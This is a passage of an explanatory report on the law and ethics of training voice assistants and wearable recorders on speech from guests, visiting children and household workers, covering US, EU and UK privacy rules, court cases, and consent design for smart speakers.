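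To recognise the owner, such software may calculate a voiceprint for everyone who speaks nearby, including guests who never enrolled, and compare it with those it has stored. The EDPB concludes that people could undergo biometric processing in this way without being informed, and sees explicit consent as the only exception that seems to apply. This is a problem for a maker that wants to exclude guests from training, because recognising the owner's voice may involve analysing theirs.

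The EDPB's recommendations reduce the problem. The device should create, store and compare voiceprints locally. Voice recognition should start only when someone needs it, for example when a user opens a banking app. The assistant could also ask whether the people present wish to be identified and wait for a positive answer. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council's position would add safeguards for some biometric verification and AI training with sensitive data. Like the rest of the package, it is not in force.

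In the United States, the strictest voiceprint law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. It requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a voiceprint. In Gundersen v. Amazon, the plaintiffs argue that Amazon violated the act through Alexa's Voice ID, which users set up by reading phrases aloud. A federal judge in Illinois let them sue as a class. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), a podcast by a law firm that defends companies in class actions, puts the class at about 1.2 million people.

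The act allows $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If each of the 1.18 million users Amazon counted as enrolled received one award, the total would be about $1.2 billion to $5.9 billion. Amazon disputes that Voice ID creates a voiceprint in the legal sense, and the judge did not decide that question when certifying the class.

These users had deliberately enrolled, so the case offers little help to bystanders. The judge certified the class partly because everyone had seen the same enrolment screens, which a guest does not see. The class definition covers people in Illinois "for whom Amazon created a voiceprint", which might include a guest if Alexa had created one. But class members are counted from enrolment records, and a guest would first have to prove that the voiceprint existed.

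In Zellmer v. Meta Platforms (2024), a similar case about faces, a man without a Facebook account sued under the Illinois law because Facebook had analysed his face in photos that friends uploaded. A federal appeals court held that the law protects people who are not customers, but he lost because the numerical descriptions that Facebook made of non-users' faces could not identify them. A guest could face the same objection if an assistant briefly compared their voice with the owner's and then discarded the data. The guest's claim would be stronger if the assistant's maker kept the voiceprint and could recognise them on a later visit.

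### California's rights for people without an account

The California Consumer Privacy Act protects residents of the state, whether or not they have bought anything from a company. A guest who lives in Los Angeles can therefore ask a large device maker what personal information it holds about them, and ask it to correct or delete that information. The maker cannot require the guest to open an account first.

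The company does have to verify who is asking, which is difficult for recordings stored under a friend's name. For people without accounts, the state's regulations generally rely on matching details the person provides with details the company already holds. A guest's name and email address will not match an unlabelled voice in someone else's Alexa history. If the company has no reasonable way to verify the guest, it can refuse the request. The law also doesn't require it to link anonymous recordings to a named person just to answer a request. The rights to access, correct and delete don't cover data that relates only to a household as a group.

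Californians have no general right to opt out of a company training its own models on their information. They can opt out of the company selling that information or sharing it for certain kinds of advertising. They can also limit some uses of sensitive information, including biometric information used to identify them. But those rights offer little help to a guest if Amazon trains Alexa on the guest's words without selling the recording or using it to identify them.

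A broader rule, which may be more useful, requires a company's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose it was collected for, or to another purpose compatible with the context. Under the regulations, this depends partly on what the person would reasonably expect, given factors such as their relationship with the company. A dinner guest usually has no relationship with the smart speaker's maker, and probably wouldn't expect a recording from a false wake to become training data. Since January 2026, the regulations have also required businesses to assess the risks of using personal information to train technology that identifies people by their physical or biological characteristics. Speaker recognition could fall under that requirement.

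Guests generally cannot enforce these rules in court, because the act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. They would have to complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general.

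## Handling recordings of children

Unlike an adult guest, a seven-year-old guest can't legally consent to training, so a parent has to decide. But a visiting child's parents are usually somewhere else and may not know that the house has a smart speaker. The host who accepted the maker's terms has no authority to consent for another family's child. Makers have a reason to want these recordings, because speech recognition has worked less well for children than for adults.

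### The American rule

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects the data of children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, writes and enforces the rule that implements it. The latest amendments, published in the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them.

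The rule covers any online service aimed at children, including the one behind a talking toy. It covers a general-purpose service, such as a smart speaker, only if the company has *actual knowledge* that it is collecting or keeping a child's personal information. If part of a general-purpose service is aimed at children, such as its children's games, the company must treat everyone who uses that part as a child. If children are not the main audience for that part, the company can instead ask users' ages first and apply the rule only to those under 13.

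The knowledge test gives makers of ordinary speakers a reason not to find out who is talking. Brandenburg and Vandris (2026), in *What Recent FTC Enforcement Actions Reveal About COPPA Risks*, advise companies to check whether they already have such knowledge. But collecting data to check ages can itself trigger the rule. One company asked the FTC to exempt photographs collected to estimate age, and the FTC declined. It would presumably object to collecting children's voices for the same purpose.

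A recording that contains a child's voice counts as personal information under COPPA, and the 2025 amendments added voiceprints to the definition. The FTC had also proposed covering all "data derived from voice data", but dropped the phrase because some of that data cannot identify anyone. A maker could therefore argue that it may keep general measurements of how children pronounce words, provided nobody could recognise a child from them.

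Companies normally need a parent's verifiable consent before they collect a child's data. Voice requests are an exception if the company collects only the audio, uses it only to respond, shares it with nobody and deletes it immediately afterwards. A company that keeps a copy for training does not qualify for the exception.

A maker can train on a child's speech with a parent's consent. The FTC wrote in its explanation of the amendments that a company may collect and keep children's data to improve a service, among other purposes. The company must publish the purpose, its business need for keeping the data and a time limit for deleting it. It must not keep the data indefinitely, and parents can have it deleted at any time.

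The FTC decided that giving children's information to third parties to train or develop AI is not an integral part of a service, so a company needs separate parental consent to do it. That decision does not address a company that trains its own models, which may need only a single consent if its notice to parents describes the training. For example, the maker of a toy built on another company's language model may need to send a child's question to that company to get an answer, but would need the parent's separate consent before letting that company train on the question.

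### The Amazon case

Amazon started selling the Echo Dot Kids Edition in May 2018, along with Alexa services for children. To use them, a parent created a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender. More than 800,000 children had a profile by the time the government sued, so Amazon knew it was recording children.

The Justice Department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed on the FTC's behalf on May 31, alleges that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings and transcripts forever unless a parent deleted them, even if the child had not used Alexa for years. Amazon said it kept the recordings to respond to commands, let parents review them and improve speech recognition. The government replied that Amazon needed a recording for only a few seconds to respond to a command, and that the other two purposes did not require keeping it forever.

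The complaint describes the recordings as "a valuable data bank" for teaching Alexa to understand children, who don't talk the way adults do.

Until mid-2019, according to the complaint, when parents asked Amazon to delete a child's recordings, it deleted the audio but kept the transcripts and could still use them to improve its products. The transcripts disappeared from the parent's screen along with the play button, which suggested that Amazon had deleted both the audio and the text. Between August 2018 and September 2019, about 30,000 employees also had access to Alexa users' recordings, and roughly half of them had no business need for it.

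Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, about $31 for each child profile, without admitting or denying the allegations. Amazon said publicly that it kept recordings until parents deleted them, both to let parents see how their children used Alexa and to provide and improve its services.

The US District Court for the Western District of Washington approved the settlement in July 2023. Its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) requires Amazon to find child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months. Amazon then has 90 days to delete the children's personal information, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again. The order also bars Amazon from using deleted data to create or improve a model or any other "data product".

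However, the order lets Amazon keep using models it made before deleting the data. A parent who deletes a year of recordings prevents later training on them but cannot undo training already done.

When the FTC announced the case, Samuel Levine, then head of its consumer protection bureau, said that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". His objection was to permanent storage, and the order doesn't stop Amazon from training on a child's recordings while it lawfully holds them. The order's rule on inactive profiles also doesn't protect a child who talks to an ordinary Echo at a friend's house, because that child has no profile on the device.

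### Enforcement since 2025 and AI toys

The main COPPA cases since then have concerned other kinds of data:

- Disney agreed to pay $10 million in September 2025. According to Reed Smith's *It's All About the Kids*, the FTC alleged that Disney had not marked some of its videos on another company's platform as made for children, which led to the collection of children's data without parental consent.
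- Apitor, a Chinese company, sells programmable robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. The Record's *FTC fines toy manufacturer for allowing Chinese third-party to collect kids' data* reports allegations that it let another company collect children's locations without parental consent.
- TikTok agreed to a $400 million settlement in August 2026 over claims that children could bypass its restricted "Kids Mode", according to MediaPost's *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M* (2026). In September a judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier agreement between TikTok and the FTC (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026)), so the outcome is uncertain.

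The Apitor case is the closest to household recordings, because a toy maker is responsible for what it lets other companies collect through its product. The same problem could arise with AI toys, which use language models to talk with children. The makers of these toys can't claim they didn't know children were talking.

In March, Senators Duckworth and Gillibrand asked the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were marketing AI toys unfairly and deceptively (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). Their letter cited OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. In June, *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (Amir, 2026) reported that apps for such toys were collecting personal data. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case yet against an AI toy maker for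 training on children's conversations.

A parent's consent for a toy covers only their own child. If the child's friend talks to the toy, the maker must either get consent from the friend's parent too or delete the friend's speech as soon as the toy has answered.

### Whether a parent's agreement binds the child

In B.F. v. Amazon, children alleged that Alexa had recorded them without their consent, in violation of state wiretap laws. Their parents had accepted Amazon's terms, including a specific consent for children's data. The terms also required customers to settle disputes through arbitration instead of in court, and Amazon argued that this clause bound the children too.

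The trial court refused to make children arbitrate their privacy claims against Amazon over Alexa recordings, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *B. F. v. Amazon.com Inc* (2021). Everyone accepted that the parents would have had to arbitrate the same claims. *Amazon Can't Force Arbitration of Minors' Privacy Lawsuit Over Alexa Recordings* (2021), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Washington law can hold people to an arbitration clause they never signed if they base their claims on the contract that contains it. The children relied only on wiretap laws, which Amazon would have to obey whatever it had agreed with their parents.

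The decision settled which forum could hear the children's claims, but not whether Amazon had broken the law or whether a parent can consent to recording on a child's behalf. The court did not publish the decision as a precedent.

A federal judge in California reached the opposite result in May 2026, in A.A. v. Roku. Six children alleged that the streaming company had collected their voice recordings, locations and viewing data for advertising. *Click, Agree, and Your Kids Are Bound* (2026) reports that the judge sent them to arbitration because their parents had accepted Roku's terms. A maker therefore can't count on either outcome, even for children who live with the device.

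A visiting child has a stronger argument, since the child's parents never accepted the terms for the host's speaker. But the parents may have their own account with the same company. In Tice v. Amazon, a woman sued over recordings made by an Alexa device that her husband had bought. She said she had accepted Amazon's general terms but never Alexa's, and the Ninth Circuit still sent her to arbitration (*Ninth Circuit Sends Alexa Surreptitious Recording Case to Arbitration*, Eric Goldman's blog). Amazon could try a similar argument against a visiting child whose parents shop there.

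### European and British rules

In the European Union, the GDPR applies whether or not the device maker knows the age of the person recorded. A company that makes general-purpose smart speakers therefore can't avoid the GDPR by not checking ages, though it might avoid COPPA that way.

Under Article 8 of the GDPR, children can consent for themselves to data use by an online service offered directly to them once they are 16, though member states can lower that age to 13. Below that age, a parent must give or authorise the consent. As with adult guests, the maker cannot match a parent's consent to an unidentified child. Relying on legitimate interest would be harder than for adults, because the GDPR requires companies to give particular weight to a child's interests.

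The United Kingdom kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU and set the age at which children can consent to data processing at 13. Its data protection regulator has an Age Appropriate Design Code, which covers services that people under 18 are likely to use, even if not designed for them. A family speaker fits that description much better than it fits COPPA's category of services aimed at children. Under the code, makers of connected toys and devices should plan for several users of different ages and avoid collecting data passively.

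### A birthday party

Suppose an American family holds a three-hour party for a seven-year-old, with eight visiting children of about the same age. A general-purpose speaker is in the living room. The host registered it and created a child profile for the birthday child. Three of the visitors have child profiles on the same company's speakers at home, and the other five have none. The birthday child makes 5 requests and the visitors make 15.

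| Child | What a parent has agreed to | What the maker can know |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday child | The host accepted the terms and consented to the use of this child's data | The child's age, if the speaker matches the request to the profile |
| Three visitors with profiles at home | Their own parents consented to the use of their data at home | That the profiles exist, but not that these children are at the party, unless it compares voices |
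| Five other visitors | Nothing | Only what the recordings reveal |

All 20 recordings go into the host's account. The three visitors' parents can't see or delete clips there and may not know to ask for them, though the maker might argue that these parents have already consented because they dealt with the same company. To find the three children's clips, the maker would have to compare every child's voice with stored voiceprints, including the voices of the five children whose parents agreed to nothing.

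COPPA may apply to one request and not to the next. A request for a song in a high-pitched voice probably does not give the maker actual knowledge of a child's age. A clip of a child saying "I'm seven too" comes much closer, especially if a human reviewer transcribes it. If a visitor then asks for a game from a children's collection, the maker may have to treat whoever is speaking as a child.

Even the birthday child's five recordings are doubtful training data, because at a party with nine children most of those recordings will contain other voices, and the host can consent only for the birthday child.

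If the maker answers each request and immediately deletes the audio, it can avoid sorting the children. It should delete the transcripts too. COPPA's voice exception would then cover all eight visitors, as long as the maker collected no other personal information from them. False wakes don't qualify because no child made a request, and the wiretap laws discussed earlier could also apply to them. A three-hour party would rarely produce a false wake.

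To do this automatically, the speaker would need a rule that does not depend on age, such as never keeping or training on speech it can't match to a consenting user. The host could also turn on a guest mode before the party, but may forget.

### Training systems that understand children

If makers excluded all children's speech from training, their systems would probably keep misunderstanding children more often than adults. This also affects privacy, because a child who has to repeat a question is recorded more.

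Training on children's speech helps speech recognisers transcribe children more accurately. *Kid-Whisper* (Attia et al., 2023) tested OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser on recordings of schoolchildren. Further training on children's speech cut the small version's word error rate from 13.9% to 9.1%. Whisper has newer competitors, so the error rates are out of date, but a reduction of about a third is large.

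The recordings behind that improvement came from the My Science Tutor corpus, not from people's homes. The corpus, which Pradhan, Cole and Ward described in 2023, contains about 400 hours of speech from some 1,300 American pupils in the third to fifth grades talking to a virtual science tutor. Companies can license it, but they should check what the families agreed to, since permission for school research may not cover a commercial assistant.

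Such a collection is narrow. It has no four-year-olds, and children discussing electricity with a tutor do not sound like children shouting across a kitchen for a song. Makers could fill the gap by asking parents who have already set up child profiles for permission to use their children's recordings. If the parents of only 1% of the 800,000 children with Amazon profiles had agreed to separate, time-limited use for training, Amazon would have had recordings of about 8,000 children, six times as many as the school corpus. Families who volunteer may not represent everyone, so a maker would also need to recruit and pay families of children whose speech its products recognize poorly, such as those with strong accents or speech disorders.

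Leaving out visiting children would cost little by comparison, because guests of any age make so few of the recordings.

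## Deciding whose agreement is needed and how to ask for it

A parent can agree to training on a young child's speech. Makers of home devices often go further and let one adult decide for all the others, because the owner is the only person they have any contact with. The case against this rests on three claims:

- Training on a recording uses the words of everyone who speaks in it.
- Permission to use people's words has to come from them, or from someone they have authorised.
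- Owners are poor stand-ins for other people, because the owner enjoys the device while others bear part of the cost.

If these claims hold, an owner can agree to training on their own speech but not on a guest's.

### Whether one person can agree for another

A clip is useful for training only because of the speech in it, so training on the clip uses the speaker's words. A maker could dispute this because training mostly makes small adjustments to a model's numerical settings. But if a reviewer corrects the transcript of a guest's remark and the maker adds the recording and transcript to a training set, the maker is using what the guest said. Background voices are less clear because the model may only learn to ignore them, though even that requires recording them.

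Sharing what someone said doesn't always require their permission. A guest who mentions a new job at dinner doesn't expect the host to ask before telling a neighbour. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that people share information under the unwritten rules of a particular setting, and that a new use violates privacy if it breaks those rules. Whether it does depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms they share it. A doctor, for example, can send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

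When the host tells a neighbour about the job, the news stays among acquaintances and follows the ordinary rules of gossip. If a false wake records the guest talking about a divorce and the maker trains on the clip, the device has sent the guest's words to a company without the guest's knowledge, and the company has used something said in confidence to develop a product. If the guest asks the speaker to play a song, the guest has chosen to send the request to the maker, and only its later use for training is new.

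On this view, training on false wakes and background talk clearly needs the speaker's permission, but it is less clear whether training on a guest's deliberate request does. The earlier experiment in which people imagined being owners or bystanders fits the theory, because the recipient and the purpose affected their answers most.

Critics can object that unwritten rules change. If people get used to smart speakers, training on dinner conversations could become normal, and the theory would then seem to allow it. Nissenbaum answers that a new practice must also serve the purposes of the setting. People go home partly to speak freely with those they trust, so a practice that makes guests watch their words would fail this test however common it became. But people can disagree about what a home is for, and the theory doesn't settle that.

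One adult can authorise another to consent for them. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) notes that the GDPR does not forbid this, provided the third party has the authority and the consent is specific and informed. The owner of a speaker does not get that authority by buying it, but may get it from a partner who says "you deal with the settings for both of us".

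The claim about costs comes from research on *interdependent privacy*, which *IDP-Bench* (2026) describes as situations where one person's privacy depends on other people's decisions to share data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, people who took a survey agreed to share their Facebook data, and the company also obtained data about their friends, who had not agreed. Uploading a contact list also reveals other people's connections, and taking a genetic test reveals information about relatives.

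Even considerate people can harm others in this way. Suppose a speaker is worth $50 a year to its owner, and each of ten regular visitors loses $10 worth of privacy. The visitors lose $100 in total, so the group is worse off. But an owner who cares a third as much about the visitors' losses as about their own gain would count only about $33 of that loss, and would buy the speaker. Biczók and Chia reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of two friends and one app. *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (2017) summarises their finding that even rational users who care about their friends might adopt apps that invade those friends' privacy.

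Training differs from this example because the maker gets most of the benefit and the owner gains very little. The speaker still works with training switched off. Owners who leave it on are therefore more likely to be inattentive than selfish, which makes it worth telling them what the setting does. *IDP-Bench* cites a 2022 study by Franz and Benlian in which greater awareness of the consequences led people to disclose less about others.

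### Replies to the argument

A host's right to set house rules doesn't replace a guest's agreement to AI training. Hosts can tell guests that the smart speaker stays on, just as they can ask them to take off their shoes, but guests can't accept or refuse a rule that nobody has mentioned. House rules also govern what happens in the house, whereas training happens elsewhere, after the guest has left, and mainly benefits a company. A partner or flatmate who lives with the owner has an equal say in the rules.

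A homeowner's authority also has limits outside the home. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* describes a British case, Fairhurst v. Woodard (2021), in which a woman complained that her neighbour's Ring cameras recorded her property. The cameras could pick up sound from up to 20 metres away. The court agreed that the cameras unjustifiably invaded her privacy, even though the neighbour had installed them for security.

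Some researchers treat staying near a recorder after a warning as agreement to be recorded. The Electronically Activated Recorder is a wearable device that records short samples of a participant's day. *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* describes a study whose participants wore a prominent written warning to comply with California law. The researchers argue, on legal advice, that the warning removes any reasonable expectation of privacy, so anyone who keeps talking has passively agreed to be recorded.

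Treating continued talk after a warning as consent is reasonable if people see the warning, understand it and can easily walk away. An unmarked speaker on a kitchen counter doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions, and a nanny who depends on the job can't easily leave. Unless the warning mentioned AI training, continuing to talk shows at most that someone accepts being recorded. The implied consent in Garner likewise covered only the recording.

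Training on a recording of a guest usually does the guest very little harm, but a few clips let a reviewer hear somebody's address or diagnosis. Most clips are dull, and four seconds of a guest's speech probably make no detectable difference to a model trained on hundreds of thousands of hours.

The argument also counts against the maker, because if one guest's words make no difference, the maker loses nothing by leaving them out. The maker could answer that all the guests' words together do matter, but then the harms add up too. Where the risk really is small, a lighter procedure makes sense. For example, a device that only counts its false wakes and keeps no audio hardly needs a guest's permission.

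**Training helps people whom speech recognition serves poorly.** This is the most serious of the four replies, because a model trained only on volunteers may work badly for everyone else. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024), a collection of videos from cameras worn by young children, shows how unrepresentative volunteers can be. In 24 of the 31 families, at least one parent had a graduate degree. Average income was about $232,000 among the 27 families that reported it.

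*Longform recordings of everyday life* (Cychosz, Romeo and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same problem in research that records families all day. People who read poorly or know little about recording technology may unintentionally agree to exploitative terms. If researchers exclude these people for that reason, speech recognition and other tools will not represent them. The paper recommends finding other ways to explain the study and ask for consent, to avoid both exploitation and exclusion.

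Makers can do the same, and pay people for their time. A nanny with a strong accent might benefit from a better model, but is also the person at risk if an employer hears the recording, so the nanny should decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. *Accessibility is not an excuse to forgo privacy* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2023) is by an author whose disability can make typing painful. The author writes that a pendant that records everything could be life-changing, but that this does not excuse recording other people without consent.

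The replies therefore justify some exceptions and lighter procedures, but do not give owners a general power to agree for others. For a designer, the argument leads to these rules:

| Recording | Whose agreement the maker needs before training |
|---|---|
| Owner's request, with no other voice | The owner's |
| Partner's or flatmate's request | That person's, which the maker can ask for once |
| Guest's request | The guest's |
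| Request with other people talking in the background | Everyone's, unless the maker can remove the other voices |
| False wake | Everyone's, which the maker can rarely get |
| Household worker's speech | The worker's, given without the employer present |

Asking workers for their agreement takes extra care. DARCLE, a research network for day-long recordings of children, tells researchers who record in nurseries and schools to make sure that teachers don't feel compelled by employers or parents to take part. If an AI maker can't make sure of the same for a nanny, it should leave the nanny's speech out of the training data.

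### Telling people and letting them refuse

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many guests notice a smart speaker's light. But a person at dinner is unlikely to be watching the counter, and most false wakes last only a few seconds. A guest who does look up can learn from the light only that the device is active, not whether the maker will keep the recording or train on it.

A spoken notice can explain more, but somebody has to give it, and hosts in Meng and colleagues' interviews rarely did. Research projects get around this by telling participants exactly what to do:

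- *Benchmarking Mental Health Status Using Passive Sensor Data* describes a study in Utah that records participants' surroundings while they are awake. State law requires only the participant's consent. The researchers nevertheless consider it an ethical requirement that other people know they may be recorded and have a chance to avoid it, so participants wear a badge about the recording.
- In an Oxford study of wearable cameras, *Generation of a Free-Living Ground-Truth Validation Dataset for Wearable Measures*, participants must explain the device to family members and people they live with, and get their verbal permission. Bystanders do not have to sign anything. The researchers supply a script and an information card in case members of the public ask questions.

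These rules give bystanders a better chance to object than a light does, but they still depend on the participant to pass on the information. *Evaluating Users' Experiences of a Child Multimodal Wearable Device* shows how this can go wrong even between parents. Usually only one parent, most often the mother, attended the introductory call about recording sound at home and then explained the study to the other. Some parents who had no concerns themselves reported that their partner did. The explanation often reassured the other parent, but the researchers would have needed to speak to both to know what each had understood.

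A physical mute button is the most reliable way for people to refuse recording, because it stops the microphones whatever the software does. But it also stops the smart speaker from working, and a guest has to touch someone else's device or ask the host to mute it. Politeness discourages guests from doing either, and few owners in Lau and colleagues' study used the button themselves.

Google's Guest Mode is easier to use when guests are visiting because the smart speaker keeps working, but somebody has to remember to turn it on. Manufacturers could let owners schedule it for times when they expect guests, such as Friday evenings. It would protect more people if the device turned it on automatically when it detected unfamiliar voices, but that would rely on voice recognition, which makes mistakes.

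Wearable recorders make refusal more awkward because the guest has to ask a person instead of pressing a button. Limitless, which makes a recording pendant, says in *Talking to someone wearing the Pendant* that the device may capture the voices of people nearby. It also says it may use the information to improve its services, including through training. Anyone who objects can ask the wearer to turn the pendant off.

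On its help page *How to ask for consent and let others know you are recording*, the company says wearers must switch off the pendant if anyone refuses. If it has already recorded someone without consent, they must either delete the audio immediately or ask that person's permission to keep it. These are good rules, but a stranger across the table is unlikely to have read them and can't check whether the wearer followed them.

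The pendant also had a "consent mode" for new voices. At launch, Tom's Guide's *Forget the Humane AI Pin* said this mode required other people's consent before the pendant could record their side of a conversation. But Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, pointed to media reports that the mode was off by default, and called this "a troubling signal about respect for privacy" in *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*. If so, the mode was a much weaker protection for bystanders, because the person recording them had to turn it on.

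### What camera and doorbell makers promise

Makers could give owners and bystanders more help than they do. For *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, a 2025 study, Liu, Acs and Biczók selected 20 leading brands of video doorbell and home camera from about 100. They read each brand's privacy policy and related documents, and graded them on six questions. All 20 fully passed the four questions about the types of data collected, the owner's control, storage and sharing, and legal compliance. The two questions about bystanders produced very different results:

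| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy acknowledge that the device may record bystanders? | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Does it provide a practical way to inform bystanders and let them object? | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The researchers write that only a minority of brands mention recording non-users, but their table lists 11 of 20 as doing so fully. They also cite a brief check that Alshehri and colleagues published in 2022, in which only two of 17 manufacturers mentioned bystander privacy. Manufacturers may now mention bystanders more often, but the two studies covered different companies and may have applied different standards.

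A privacy policy that mentions bystanders does not necessarily help them. Google Nest's policy counted as acknowledging bystanders because it tells owners that they, not Nest, are responsible for obeying the law, which may include getting visitors' explicit consent. The researchers quote similar clauses from ten brands and, like Nest's, none puts the maker in touch with visitors. Netatmo tells owners that they "must inform your visitors", and SimpliSafe makes them "solely responsible" for the legality of recordings. EZVIZ has owners guarantee that anyone else whose information they submit has agreed to it.

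The results describe what companies promise in their policies rather than what their hardware does. Nest received only a "partly" for informing bystanders, with the comment that it lacked built-in signals, yet Google commits elsewhere to showing a light or similar signal when a camera sends it video. Some cameras may therefore warn people despite the zero in the table. But a light alone would not earn full marks, because it gives visitors no way to object. The study also leaves out smart speakers.

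Ring and Nest describe the owner as the controller of recordings and themselves as processors. That may be accurate when they store clips for the owner, but by the EDPB's reasoning about voice assistants, it would not apply to a maker that trains its own models on the footage.

Liu and colleagues recommend practical help for owners, such as notice stickers, simple consent forms, areas the camera does not record and scheduled times when it is off. A sticker on the front door would work better than a light in the living room, because guests would see it before they started talking. If the maker trains AI on the recordings, that should be on the sticker too.

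### Asking for consent aloud

Alexa already lets users agree to something by voice. When another company's app requests personal data, such as a name or location, Alexa reads out the request and the user answers "I approve" or "no". Amazon designed this for sharing data with apps, but it is a useful model for asking guests whether their speech can be used for training.

Seymour, Coté and Such (2022) argue in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* that asking in the middle of a conversation can undermine informed consent. The user has eight seconds to respond, and speech can't convey much information in a usable form. Withdrawing consent requires a different process from giving it. Users also can't tell by ear whether Amazon or the app's developer is speaking.

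For their 2023 paper, Seymour and colleagues asked eight experts from universities, industry and the public sector to rate 41 possible requirements for spoken consent. The experts stayed anonymous to one another and could revise their ratings after reading the others' comments. Seven requirements scored very highly for relevance, practicality and ease of use:

- The user must give a clear affirmative answer.
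- The assistant should explain how to withdraw consent.
- Users should be able to withdraw it with a voice command.
- The consent request should sound clearly different from an app, for example by using another voice.
- The request should mention any tracking of the user.
- Apps that use spoken consent must publish a privacy policy.
- The platform should regularly check that links to those policies still work.

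Eight experts can't represent everyone who works on the subject, and the study did not test the requirements on users. Still, most of the list could apply to a guest. An assistant might ask, "May Amazon keep your requests tonight to improve Alexa? Say 'I agree' or 'no'. To change your mind later, say 'delete my requests'." That takes about nine seconds to say, yet it omits whether people would review the recordings and how long Amazon would keep them. The experts also had difficulty deciding what to include. They agreed that the purpose of data use was relevant but not on whether the assistant should always state it aloud.

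The guest may also want to withdraw after going home, when they can no longer give the host's speaker a command. Cychosz and colleagues suggest giving research participants a QR code that leads to a web page where they can ask for the last five minutes to be deleted. A speaker with a screen could show a similar code for the evening's requests, so that a guest could delete them later without opening an account.

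When a device asks a guest for consent in front of other people, the answer may be unreliable. The host may say "I agree" from across the room, and the device may wrongly identify the host as the guest. The researchers note that earlier work found high error rates in the voice profiles meant to tell speakers apart. A guest may also say yes because refusing would seem rude. The maker could reduce this pressure by treating silence as a refusal and having the device answer requests whether or not the guest agrees.

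If a smart speaker asked for consent at every visit, guests would soon stop listening. The experts worried about this "consent fatigue", and one thought that asking once was enough. To reduce how often the speaker asks, Seymour and colleagues propose using contextual integrity to choose default settings based on what a representative group of people considers appropriate. The group would have to include guests and household workers as well as owners.

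Defaults work much better for refusing than for agreeing. Seymour and colleagues note that a general "yes" given in advance isn't specific or informed enough for the GDPR, because the person doesn't yet know which company will use the data or why. Existing tools such as Global Privacy Control, which sends websites a general signal, handle only refusals. A maker can therefore adopt "do not train on guests" as a default without asking anyone, but not "train on guests".

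A request for consent must also give the guest a real choice. The British data protection regulator explains in its guidance that asking for consent is misleading if the maker intends to rely on legitimate interest and train on the recordings even if the guest refuses.

### A dinner with four guests

Suppose a speaker shows a notice about training, half of all guests notice it, and 80% of those who notice agree. The chance that a particular guest has agreed is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. If four guests come to dinner and each decides independently, the chance that all of them have agreed is:

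*0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0256, or about 2.6%*

At 97 dinners out of 100, at least one guest has not agreed. These rates are assumptions, not measurements, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers:

| What happens | Chance that all four guests have agreed |
|---|---|
| Half notice and 80% of those agree | 2.6% |
| The host tells everyone at half of dinners, and 80% agree | 20% |
| Everyone always notices and 80% agree | 41% |
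| Everyone always notices and 95% agree | 81% |

The second row is higher because the guests at a dinner either all learn about the training or none do. Even if every guest were told, 97.4% of guests would have to agree for a four-guest dinner to have a 90% chance of everyone agreeing. Real guests may also influence one another, since one objection could encourage others to object and a cheerful "yes" could discourage them.

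A maker doesn't always need everyone at the table to agree, because a clip may contain only one or two voices. Under the original assumptions, the maker could use 40% of clips with one guest's voice and 16% of clips with two guests' voices, if it knew who was speaking and whether each had agreed.

Treating silence as agreement would hide how many guests never saw the notice. For example, if half the guests miss the notice, 40% see it and agree, and 10% see it and refuse aloud, the maker would count 90% as having agreed. More than half of that group (50 out of 90) would never have known they had a choice. The count would be even further off if some guests were too polite to refuse aloud.

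### Leaving out every voice that has not opted in

An opt-in rule excludes everyone from training unless they have personally agreed. It protects guests without requiring them to notice a light, find a button or embarrass their host. It also makes mistakes less harmful, because a maker that misses someone's agreement only loses a usable clip, while one that misses an objection under an opt-out rule trains on the words of someone who refused.

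Such a rule can work in online meetings. Webex's *Explicit consent in meetings* describes a setting that asks every participant for consent before the software records, transcribes or summarises a meeting. Anyone who refuses can still listen but moves to a read-only mode. This works because each participant usually joins from their own device, so the software can track who has answered and block contributions from anyone who refuses.

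The same microphones pick up everyone in a kitchen. The maker can't block a guest's voice without first separating it from the others, and it would be absurd to ask the guest to sit in silence. If someone in the home refuses to have their voice used for training, the smart speaker can still answer the request, but the maker should then discard the clip.

Under an opt-in rule, a maker would lose few recordings of guests' requests, and it can ask partners and flatmates for permission to use theirs. The larger loss would be much of the natural background talk that makes household audio difficult to transcribe. Recordings from volunteers' homes could replace some of this talk, but only if everyone present agreed.

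### How researchers handle recordings made in homes

Researchers have recorded family life for years, and others train models on the recordings. The researchers' rules for participants are usually stricter than those of device makers, but they treat visitors less consistently.

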